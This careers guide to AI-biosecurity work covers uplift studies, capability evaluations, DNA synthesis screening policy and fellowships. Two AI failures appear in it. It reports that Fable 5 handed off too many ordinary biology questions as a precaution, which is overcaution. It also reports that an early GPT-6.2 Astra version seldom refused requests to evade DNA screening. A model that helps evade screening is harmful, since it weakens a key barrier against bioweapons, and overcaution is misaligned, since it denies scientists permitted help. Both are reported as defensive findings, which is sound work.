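# Careers in AI and biosecurity

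## What is AI-biosecurity work, and what does a risk assessor do?

Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and limit disease outbreaks, especially those caused by misuse or an accident. The field has long employed virologists, epidemiologists, laboratory-safety officers and arms-control specialists. A newer and much smaller group works on how artificial intelligence changes the risk, a subject insiders write as "AIxBio". They work for government institutes, think tanks, non-profit testing organisations and the AI companies themselves.

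People who work in AI biosecurity worry about two kinds of AI system, for different reasons. The main worry about general chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, is that they could enable more people to do harm. A chatbot can explain a method, or suggest why an experiment failed, to someone who would otherwise have needed training or a helpful colleague. Biological AI models are trained on data such as protein or genome sequences. Beginners struggle to use them, so the worry is what a skilled user could make. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, described an example in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Researchers took Evo 2, a model of genome sequences, trained it further on about 15,000 viruses that infect bacteria, and had it write new ones. Many of the new viruses worked in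 the laboratory, and the most unusual differed by about 7% from anything known in nature.

The remedies also differ. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can block requests and close accounts, but most biological models are free to download, along with their code and data, so people can use them without going through a company. The distinction between chatbots and biological models may not last. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) may increasingly coordinate several biological tools across a whole experiment. Users would then need less skill to use those tools.

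The jobs fall into four kinds. Risk assessors measure whether AI systems could help someone cause serious biological harm. Safeguards staff build the refusals, filters, monitoring and account enforcement that stop or detect misuse. Others work on the supply chain, mainly on DNA synthesis screening (checking synthetic DNA orders and the customers who place them). Policy staff write the rules and advise the people who vote on them.

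Safeguards work involves a constant trade-off with ordinary science. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, found that its Fable 5 model was passing too many everyday health and biology questions to another model as a precaution. An update cut those hand-offs by about 85%, but Fable 5 still hands off requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design. A risk assessor's job is to find out how much the model could help someone dangerous, and how strict the filter is should depend on the answer.

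### From a vague worry to a briefing

The statement "AI could help terrorists make a bioweapon" is too vague to test. An assessor first has to specify who would be using the AI, what they are trying to do, what help they would have had anyway, and what would count as success. Assessors usually try to estimate uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other tools they have, such as a search engine.

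A laboratory trial from the summer of 2025 illustrates the steps. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether chatbots help beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to produce a virus. The five hands-on tasks ranged from using a pipette to growing cells and making a virus that stood in for a dangerous one. Participants received a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no protocol. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

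The next step is to choose a comparison group. Some people manage a good deal without AI, so a success rate without one would mean little. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked chatbots on their devices and on the network. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The blog post *The Rice Blast Experiment Buried in Fable 5's Safety Report* (2026) describes an Anthropic exercise with a different comparison, in which six biology PhDs, some of them specialists in plant disease and the rest general microbiologists, all worked with the same model. That design can show whether AI lets a generalist keep up with a specialist, but it cannot measure uplift,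 because nobody worked without the model.

Someone then has to score the results. In the laboratory trial, assessors applied criteria fixed in advance, without knowing which group a participant belonged to. Of the 77 people with chatbots, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%), which is not a meaningful difference. The chatbot group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the gap fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the results are consistent with either no help or moderate help, but they make a very large effect unlikely for the models of that summer.

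The way results are scored can change a study's conclusion. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biology tests for AI, together with the research institute RAND. One task required participants to pick the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which takes reasoning but no manual skill. In the original coding, 56 people in the chatbot group chose correctly but only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that the obstacle was poor manual skill. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The new count found that only 29 had both the right pieces and the right method. The success rate at the bench could therefore be as high as 41%, about twice what the first count implied.

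Bad advice from the chatbots thus explains part of what had looked like a lack of hands-on skill. Noticing this required people who could read a cloning notebook. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, but concede that nobody can know how the people who chose wrongly would have done in the lab.

Trials like this are too slow for most decisions about releasing a model. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, observed in a post on the trial's lessons that in-depth studies often do not fit commercial release schedules. Assessors therefore rely on capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do by itself. The best known in this area is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, often with a photograph. Each question has perhaps ten options,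 several of them correct, and a model must select all the correct ones to get the mark. Virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities.

Newer tests look less like exams. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI asks a model to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have read the answers.

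SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how quickly a risk assessment can move. SecureBio received access to OpenAI's new model on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November. Excluding refusals, the model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which SecureBio had also assessed. Overall, SecureBio saw mixed changes and no sudden jump in biological ability.

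The more useful finding was that an early version, tested with the outer filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of SecureBio's requests for help getting round DNA synthesis screening. Earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a revised version that refused every time. Versions with the full public safeguards had also refused every time, so the fault was in a second layer of protection, which matters if somebody defeats the first.

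A briefing to a company can have that kind of direct effect, but briefings to governments work more slowly. SecureBio gave several government briefings in 2025, including one on national security and another to policymakers who handle export controls. To judge test results, outsiders need to know how the testers got them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and drew up STREAM, a standard for reporting what a chemical or biological test measures, how the testers ran it and how the results fed into decisions.

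### The teams at the UK AI Security Institute and RAND

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI systems, often before release. Its Chem-Bio team advertised for a virologist in 2026, and the duties in UK AISI's *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* closely follow the sequence above. The virologist turns ambiguous questions about biological risk into evaluations, helps decide on scoring rubrics and expert review, interprets the results and their likely errors, and writes briefings for senior officials. The institute wants someone who can tell when a model's output is scientifically meaningful and when it is "merely plausible-sounding", and who can reason about tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain only by doing the work. The job calls for discretion because it involves information hazards, true information whose spread could help someone do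 harm. It also requires security clearance.

The same UK AISI team has also advertised two quite different roles. *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* is for someone who can work directly with specialised models, and *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* is for someone who can keep the research progressing.

| Post | Main work | Biology required | AI skills required |
|---|---|---|---|
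| Virologist | Design and interpret tests of what AI systems can do with pathogens | PhD in virology, microbiology or a close field, or equivalent experience | Enough fluency to argue about test design; coding is a bonus |
| Biological-models researcher | Test protein-design and similar models, check computer results against experiments, find out whether safeguards on such models work | Enough molecular biology to judge data and outputs | Hands-on experience with biological models; training or evaluating models in PyTorch; solid Python |
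| Technical programme manager | Turn loose questions into research plans; run joint technical work with defence and health agencies | None, though a life-science background helps | Fluency, plus a record of managing research |

The virologist and the biological-models researcher work on the same team, but their job requirements differ so much that they could hardly swap jobs. A bench scientist who has never trained a model can apply for the virologist post but has little chance of getting the researcher post. The team also includes software and machine-learning engineers. A virologist can reasonably aim to learn enough Python to work comfortably with them, but learning enough to replace them would take far longer, and the virologist post does not require it.

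RAND, the American policy research institute, houses its AI-biosecurity work in the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). RAND describes CAST as building on two earlier centres, the Meselson Center and the Technology and Security Policy Center, but gives no date for the change. CAST's page now mentions the Meselson Center only as a predecessor, so anyone who knows RAND's biosecurity work under that name can look for vacancies under CAST.

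RAND's *Staff* page lists separate heads for AIxBio and for Biorisk and Resilience. The AIxBio side studies what AI and biotechnology together make possible, and how to prevent or deter misuse. The resilience side assumes that prevention will sometimes fail, so it works on detecting new pathogens early, containing outbreaks, physically protecting critical spaces and keeping essential services running. CAST also has a programme on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. A biologist who cares about pandemics but has little interest in chatbots could work there.

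CAST tests AI systems partly through Canary, a joint initiative with METR. According to RAND's *Canary* page, RAND contributes policy research and METR contributes its experience in evaluating AI systems that act autonomously. The Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding scheme, raised about $38 million for Canary, of which about $17 million went to METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The goal, according to The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024), is that by 2027 any new AI system should be able to undergo rigorous safety evaluation before its release.

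Jeffrey Lee is one such assessor. According to his RAND profile, he has a doctorate in molecular biology and a master's degree in public health, came to RAND as a policy fellow, and now designs evaluations of AI systems. RAND also takes on research residents in AI and biosecurity. The residency listed on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a jobs site, is full-time and open to people working remotely or in five American cities. The work is closer to policy analysis than to test design. Residents apply quantitative and qualitative methods to security problems and write briefs for technical and general readers. The listing does not give the length of the term.

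### Novices or trained biologists?

Moulange thinks the field has focused too much on novices. Many AI companies' safety rules depend on whether a model could help a novice build a known biological threat, and most uplift studies have tested novices. He suspects this is partly because undergraduates are cheap to recruit and easy to find.

Moulange argues that good advice helps most in the middle of a curve plotting a person's chance of success against their expertise. The curve is flat at the bottom, where people fail however much coaching they get, steep in the middle, and flat at the top, where people would succeed alone. He compares this with coding assistants, which help software engineers more than people who have never programmed. The steep part also moves with the difficulty of the task. For a crude attack it may lie among novices, while for science that nobody has yet managed, only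 a state programme may have enough expertise to benefit.

The evidence on trained people tends to support Moulange's view. He cites Anthropic's trials with PhD-level biologists, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no real advantage in early 2025, Claude 4 Opus gave some, and Opus 4.5 brought participants close to the company's danger threshold by the end of that year. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 with 33 PhD-level biologists, those with the model averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. No plan was fully workable. The trials were small, and the biologists worked only on paper. The known cases also involve trained people. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons.

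AI can still help novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared beginners working on biology problems at a computer with and without AI. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, which is somewhat higher than the ratio of those percentages. On the Virology Capabilities Test, AI raised the beginners' average from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the human specialists' score.

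Sceptics can cite that last number, because beginners with a chatbot beat virologists on a virology test, yet only about one in twenty finished the laboratory sequence with models of the same general kind. Turner (2026), who has spent some 15 years in and around biodefence, examines how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*. A test question supplies the relevant facts, whereas in a laboratory the user has to notice what went wrong, describe it properly to the chatbot and recognise a bad answer. OpenAI concedes part of this in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a new benchmark partly because existing ones, built on images chosen for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of everyday experiments.

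SecureBio's scientists answer that inexperience is a poor safeguard. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, which people can learn. The second look at the trial notebooks partly supports them, because some of the failures came from errors in advice that newer models no longer make. The sceptics seem right that a test score alone is weak evidence of what happens at the bench. However, their best evidence concerns novices and comes from models that are now more than a year old. No public laboratory trial appears to have compared trained biologists with and without AI, which would best test Moulange's argument.

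This disagreement affects which skills are worth learning. If Moulange is right, employers need people who can write tasks that challenge a PhD biologist, recruit enough such biologists to get a clear answer, and think realistically about who might attempt an attack and with what resources. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises his advice by listing a security mindset as the key skill, and adds that people with deep national-security experience are especially needed. If the sceptics are right, the people in short supply are experimentalists who can run a controlled trial in a working laboratory and statisticians who can plan one large enough to give a clear answer. Either way, there is little future in writing more quiz questions of the kind that models already answer better than specialists do.

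## What jobs does DNA synthesis screening create?

Many biosecurity specialists count on DNA synthesis screening to stop people whom an AI company's safeguards have failed to stop. An AI model that helps people get around screening, as an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra did, is therefore a concern.

Biologists usually order synthetic DNA online. Before filling an order, the supplier uses software to compare it with sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic code linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The supplier also verifies who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. If the software flags an order, an employee reviews it, because a match can be innocent. The customer may be developing a vaccine, or a harmless organism may carry the same sequence. The reviewer can approve the order, ask for more information or reject it. If the supplier cannot resolve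 a case, it reports it to the authorities.

Screening does not depend on how the customer got the design. Someone who talks a chatbot out of a refusal or uses a downloaded biological model still needs physical material. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe synthesis as the point where a digital sequence becomes physical genetic material, and report that researchers still see it as the main place to intercept misuse. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that a focus on synthetic DNA leaves open other ways of making a dangerous pathogen, according to a Chinese news report by Wang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

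### What the rules require

American screening was voluntary for many years. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that followed a screening framework, but the suppliers largely vouched for themselves. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the terms in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

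Under the policy, anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop synthesizers that make them, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA and RNA) with a service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesizers must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who violates the policy can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole university. The rules take effect in stages, the last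 in October 2027.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells to both covered and uncovered customers may choose to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening.

Two bipartisan bills would close that gap. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen their orders and customers, according to Bergeson and Hutton's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). H.R. 10197 followed in the House on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither had become law by 12 November, when NTI urged the sponsors to merge them and aim for enactment early in the next Congress.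 Pending bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

DNA synthesis screening has unusually broad support. An open letter published on 3 June 2026 called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) lists life scientists, national-security experts and former White House officials among the signatories. The chief executives of the major AI companies also backed it, according to HEAL Security's *Open Letter* (2026). Those companies would benefit because reliable screening would make a failure of their own safeguards less dangerous.

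The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory for everyone who makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. They also report that a New Zealand bill with a screening mandate has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national policy, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol. American rules also affect some foreign companies, because suppliers anywhere must comply to sell to federally funded US buyers. US buyers as a whole account for roughly 30–40% of the world's purchases.

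### The work behind the rules

**Standards and testing.** NIST has the most technical work. It must write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and red-team screeners and suppliers by acting as an adversary to see what gets through. In an early exercise of this kind, Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues built a set of test sequences from current screening recommendations and sent it, without the answers, to the developers of screening tools. Every tool had more than 95% sensitivity (the share of concerning sequences it caught) and 97% accuracy. Most of the disagreements involved a single tool, and the team traced them to differences in method or in how developers defined a sequence of concern.

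That exercise covered baseline screening, so the high scores are weak evidence of how well screening catches sequences designed to be hard to recognise. It does show that a tester needs bioinformatics, statistics, and enough microbiology to argue about whether a gene makes an organism dangerous or merely occurs in a dangerous one.

**Screening software** is the natural entry point for programmers and machine-learning researchers. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) offers a free, open-source screening tool called the Common Mechanism. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the tool's methods, which include a search for the regulated pathogen that an order most resembles. Specialist firms, nearly all of them American according to Mehta and Hopkins, also sell screening and customer checks to DNA suppliers.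 NSTM-6 should bring these firms business, because a small supplier will probably find it cheaper to buy verified screening than to build its own.

The harder research problem is that AI can design sequences that screening against a list of known threats would miss. AI companies do some of this research. Google DeepMind's biosecurity and provenance teams have built SynthID Bio, a proof of concept that watermarks AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents it as a way to give DNA suppliers more confidence in what they ship. Work like this requires people who understand both protein models and software.

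Suppliers need compliance staff to examine flagged orders, verify customers and decide what to report. Under British guidance, suppliers verify identity for every order, ask customers to update their details every 18 months and, for some organisms, require proof that the customer may legally have the sequence, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. A reviewer needs enough molecular biology to recognise a harmless match, and a working knowledge of export controls and the rules on dangerous pathogens. Much of the other work resembles banks' "know your customer" checks, so experience in financial compliance would help.

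**University biosafety offices.** Universities buy a lot of synthetic DNA, and someone has to check that it comes from the right suppliers. Under the 2024 framework, Wayne State University told researchers on its *Nucleic Acid Synthesis* page to contact its health and safety office if they made their own sequences. Wang reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the new policy to add heavily to biosafety officers' workload. A separate federal policy from July 2026 also holds institutions accountable for evaluating and reporting on high-risk research, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

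A university can give the extra work to existing staff, so it may not create new posts. But the penalties give administrators a reason to take the work seriously. The job suits people with laboratory experience who can also read grant conditions and work with a purchasing department.

**Legislation and policy.** The people who draft and debate these rules work for Congress, think tanks and scientific associations. Rebecca Mackelprang, for example, is Director for Security Programs at the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a research association. *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, June 2025) recommended that federal grantees buy only from suppliers that had passed an outside assessment of their screening. NSTM-6 adopted a similar principle 17 months later, though it is unclear how much this submission contributed. State legislatures also offer openings,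 and screening bills have been introduced in New York and California. The work requires knowledge of how statutes, budgets and agencies operate, and enough biology to judge, for example, what a 50-nucleotide threshold would catch.

**International standards.** IBBIS also leads a consortium that tries to harmonise screening standards across countries. The main international standard, ISO 20688-2:2024, covers double-stranded DNA but not RNA, so *Closing the implementation gap* (Peresson and Stadler, 2026) recommends that the EU confirm whether existing methods work for RNA. It also proposes a central EU list of sequences of concern and independent bodies to certify suppliers. If the EU adopts similar measures, Europe will need people who can combine genomics with product regulation and data-protection law. The paper cites a RAND Europe model in which compulsory screening avoids about €6 of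 losses for every €1 spent, but any such estimate depends on a guess about how likely an attack is.

**Grantmaking.** Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, hired Tessa Alexanian in November 2026 to run its DNA security programme. She had spent several years at IBBIS building the Common Mechanism, persuading suppliers around the world to use it and advising on policy. She also co-wrote a 2025 paper in *Science* on protecting screening against protein-design AI. Grantmakers have to judge technical, commercial and political proposals, and Alexanian had done all three kinds of work. Few applicants could match her record, but it suggests that building a tool people use can lead to a job in grantmaking.

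In Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Sentinel says that its strategy requires secure benchtop synthesizers but that, as far as it can tell, "not a single person works on this full-time". NSTM-6 makes this work more urgent, because someone has to design and test machines that refuse unauthorised jobs. Gronvall adds that the policy covers only new machines, and that it encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones but doesn't require them to. An engineer who knows device security and is willing to learn some synthesis chemistry would have very little competition, but might have to raise the money for their own post. Sentinel invites people who want to work on such a problem to get in touch.

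### Is it a safe bet?

Funding is the weakest point, because NIST's new duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University notes that the agency must do a great deal in a short time without knowing whether the money will come. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 3029* (2026) would authorise $5 million a year for NIST's screening work from 2027 to 2031. The bill moved to the Senate on 21 July 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025). Even if it becomes law, Congress would have to appropriate the money separately, so anyone considering a NIST post has reason to ask how long its funding lasts.

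A future president could also rewrite the policy. The Trump administration withdrew the Biden order behind the 2024 framework, then in May 2025 ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came 15 months late. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned of "policy whiplash between administrations" in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) and asked Congress to put the rules into law. However, both administrations wanted screening, and the Trump administration made it stricter. A long delay may be the greater danger to a career, because employers put off hiring while they do not know what the rules will require.

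Technology's effect on screening is harder to predict. Sentinel's goals for 2030 are that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. In February 2026 it was "doubling down" on screening after evaluating more than 200 other physical points of control. By November it was more cautious, because advances in DNA assembly and AI agents mean that many current screening methods may no longer be enough by themselves. Sentinel, which has more invested in screening than almost anyone, is funding improvements and remains optimistic, but says it would give screening a lower priority if technology made it less robust.

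Some of these skills would still be useful then. Janika Schmitt is starting a Sentinel programme on other parts of the supply chain, beginning with contract research companies, automated laboratories and materials such as live pathogens. Sentinel also wants better ways to warn law enforcement of misuse. People who have learned to verify customers and investigate suspicious orders could probably move into that work with little retraining. A specialist in one sequence-matching algorithm would find it harder to change jobs, unless they also knew enough about protein models to work on those directly. Biosafety officers are less likely than either group to have to change jobs, because their laboratories would need them with or without a screening policy.

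## How do people get in, and from what background?

People come to AI biosecurity from laboratories, software teams, hospitals and government offices. Most know one of its three subjects (biology, AI and policy) well and have to learn enough of another to work with its specialists. The table gives a realistic first target for each of six common backgrounds, and a free or inexpensive way to test fit.

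| Starting point | Suitable role | Skill usually missing | Cheap test of fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-lab biologist | Designing and interpreting tests of AI systems | Enough fluency in AI to argue about test design | Ask a chatbot to troubleshoot some harmless failed experiments, and note where its advice would mislead a beginner |
| Computational biologist | Testing biological AI models or building screening software | Thinking like an adversary | Run a free screening tool on harmless sequences and try to explain its false alarms |
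| Machine-learning engineer | Building evaluations or safeguards | Enough biology to tell whether a result matters | Enter a hackathon on AI and biosecurity |
| Public-health professional | Research on outbreak resilience, or advising government | Knowledge of what current AI systems can do | Take a free part-time course |
| Policy specialist | Work on screening or AI rules for a legislature or think tank | Enough science to question an expert | Write a two-page memo on the new US screening policy and ask a biologist to criticise it |
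| Student | Research assistant or junior think-tank fellow | A track record | Do a part-time research project with a mentor |

Job adverts suggest that fluency in the second subject is usually enough. UK AISI, for example, advertised for a virologist with a doctorate or equivalent experience, who need not be a machine-learning researcher. Nelly Mak, who helped re-examine the notebooks from the 2025 laboratory trial, also came from virology. According to SecureBio, she did a PhD on the natural hosts of animal viruses that infect people and postdoctoral work on HIV before working on AI evaluations.

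Mak now mentors newcomers, and her requirements vary with the project. For building evaluations, she wants engineering skill with language models and some knowledge of biosecurity. For threat modelling, which means working out who might misuse AI and how, she asks for a sceptical and analytical mind but lists no technical qualifications. An intelligence analyst could apply for a threat-modelling project but would struggle with building evaluations.

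### 80,000 Hours' advice

80,000 Hours' *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity* describes four groups of people who suit the field: scientific experts, policy specialists, communicators and "practical builders", who can run a business, manufacture things or manage operations. The guide covers pandemic prevention as a whole, including respirators and germ-killing ultraviolet light, so its emphasis on builders applies less to AI testing, where most of the work is research. Builders have better prospects in DNA synthesis screening, which needs products that suppliers will buy.

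The guide doesn't treat a doctorate as essential for scientists. It cites Cassidy Nelson and Georgia Ray, whose research contributed to an influential set of American biodefence recommendations before either had a PhD. As a rough gauge of ability, it suggests asking whether one could get into one of the world's top 30 or so PhD programmes in the subject.

80,000 Hours recommends four ways to test fit, listed here from least to most effort: asking people in the field what they do all day, working through a reading list, taking a course, and joining a fellowship. A conversation takes an hour and can rule out a job before someone spends years preparing for it.

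80,000 Hours advises people in mid-career to look for the best use of the strengths they already have. They may have to change research area or employer, but seldom need to retrain. This fits the UK AISI advert. A machine-learning engineer who took a biology doctorate would spend years learning what their future colleagues already know. The advice applies less to someone set on a post that requires a doctorate. 80,000 Hours also says that people should still explore at this stage, and that someone who has just finished a biotechnology PhD, for example, might want some exposure to policy. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, offers grants to people who need money to change careers.

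Grace Braithwaite moved into biosecurity mid-career. She left her job as a doctor in Britain's National Health Service for operations work in Cambridge, and in 2023 co-founded the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, which has employed her full-time since November 2025. She credits a weekly working group, where she met Richard Moulange and others when she had only just heard of biosecurity.

### BlueDot's course

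BlueDot Impact's *Biosecurity*, a free online course that requires no biology, is the obvious place to start. It takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. For each session, participants do two or three hours of reading and writing, then discuss the material on a two-hour video call with about eight others and an expert facilitator.

The course syllabus in BlueDot Impact's *Building a Pandemic-Proof World* is mostly about pandemics in general, with 70 minutes on AI and biosecurity followed by an overview of prevention. Participants can then spend about an hour on a topic such as AI safeguards, DNA synthesis screening or the governance of risky research. Later units cover detecting infections, blocking transmission and developing vaccines and treatments. In the last unit, participants choose a focus and write a one-page plan. An hour on screening should show participants whether they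 want to read more, though it will not qualify them to review DNA orders.

There is little evidence about how the course affects people's careers. BlueDot lists 25 places where its alumni work, including Anthropic, RAND, SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute. But the list covers all its courses, including two on AI safety and AI governance, and BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. Some of the alumni at these places probably had those jobs already, and others would have got them anyway. So the list doesn't show that the biosecurity course leads to jobs, and BlueDot gives no placement rate for it. The better reasons to take the course are that it's free and short, and that graduates can apply for project grants.

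A hackathon is an even shorter test. BlueDot Impact's *AI x Bio Hackathon* required no biosecurity experience, and its prizes included a fast track to a fellowship in Massachusetts.

### Fellowships

In most fellowships that newcomers consider, a mentor supervises a short research project. ERA runs one on AI and biosecurity in Cambridge, England. EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* (2026) gives the terms for last summer's round. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers in Berkeley and London, now has a biosecurity track. Pivotal ran its first biodefence fellowship in London this year. SPAR arranges part-time remote projects and added biosecurity in 2026.

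The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) has a newer programme on AI and biosecurity, and advertised for a manager to run it in *Program Lead, AIxBio*. The best guide to the programme's likely terms is CBAI's established AI safety fellowship, described in *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*.

The Horizon Fellowship places people in policy jobs in Washington. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) sets out the terms. Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity (ELBI) offers training and contacts to people who already have a career or are well into a degree. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Fellowship* gives the entry rules, and its *Center announces fellows accepted to 2026 ELBI class* describes the fellowship year.

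| Programme | Length | Who can apply | Funding | Published outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA, AI and biosecurity | 10 weeks | Anyone 18 or over; visa support | £34,125 a year pro rata (about £6,600), plus housing | About half of the first cohort in biosecurity jobs |
| CBAI (terms of its AI safety fellowship) | 9 weeks | US work permit required in spring 2026 | $10,000, plus housing for non-locals | Some employers named, no rate |
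| MATS, biosecurity track | 12 weeks | No fixed background; visa support | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | 75% of pre-2026 alumni of all tracks work in AI safety or security |
| SPAR | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week | Undergraduates to professionals | Unpaid as of 2025 | None for biosecurity |
| Pivotal, biodefence | 9 weeks | Anyone 18 or over | £6,000–£8,000, plus help with travel and housing | None yet |
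| Horizon | 6 months for juniors, 12 for others; renewable | People with the right to work in the US | Salary at an annual rate of $78,000, $130,000 or at least $190,000, by level | Over 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles |
| ELBI | 1 year, part-time, with three workshops | People with a graduate degree, a doctoral place or three years' experience | Sponsored events | Over 330 alumni, no rate |

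The placement figures need careful interpretation. The ERA figure comes from Braithwaite, who helped set up the fellowship, and she doesn't give the size of the cohort or say how many already worked in biosecurity. The MATS figure covers a group that mostly trained as AI safety researchers, and it is too early to reflect any effect of the biosecurity track.

Horizon's 90% is the most impressive figure, but Horizon chooses people who already want to work in policy. *Getting your foot in the door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) measured how much that kind of selection matters by comparing fellows with unsuccessful finalists in four other American public-service fellowships, none in biosecurity. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job in the year after the fellowship, and some of the gap lasted at least eight years. But 57% of the unsuccessful finalists also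 worked in government at some point. If Horizon is similar, it helps a good deal, but many of its fellows would have worked in government without it.

A fellowship may also lead only to another fellowship. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined more than 600 profiles from nine programmes, including MATS, ERA and Pivotal, and found that over 10% of fellows went on to another fellowship. A further fellowship may be useful training for a student, but someone with a family and a mortgage may want to ask how many of the last cohort found permanent work.

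Anyone starting in December 2026 has missed the 2027 rounds of Horizon and ELBI and the winter round of MATS. SPAR's spring 2026 round closed on 14 January, so its spring 2027 round may be the earliest option if SPAR keeps to the same calendar.

### Can a beginner get hired?

A young person who had looked for a job in the field argues in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that it encourages beginners but then hires people with credentials. Students can easily find courses and short projects, but the full-time jobs tend to go to former congressional staff, microbiology PhDs and experienced engineers. Small non-profits have urgent work and little time to train anyone, so they find it easier to bring in someone with ten years' experience in another field. The writer wants the field to tell students plainly if they need five or ten years of preparation first.

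A member of 80,000 Hours' staff replied with counts from its job board, which carried 287 biosecurity postings in 2025. Staff had tagged 32 as entry-level and 12 as either entry-level or junior (one to four years' experience), together 15% of the total. Another 69 were junior, and 31 were junior or mid-career. About half of the postings were therefore open to people with less than five years' experience, and 133 (46%) were for people with at least five.

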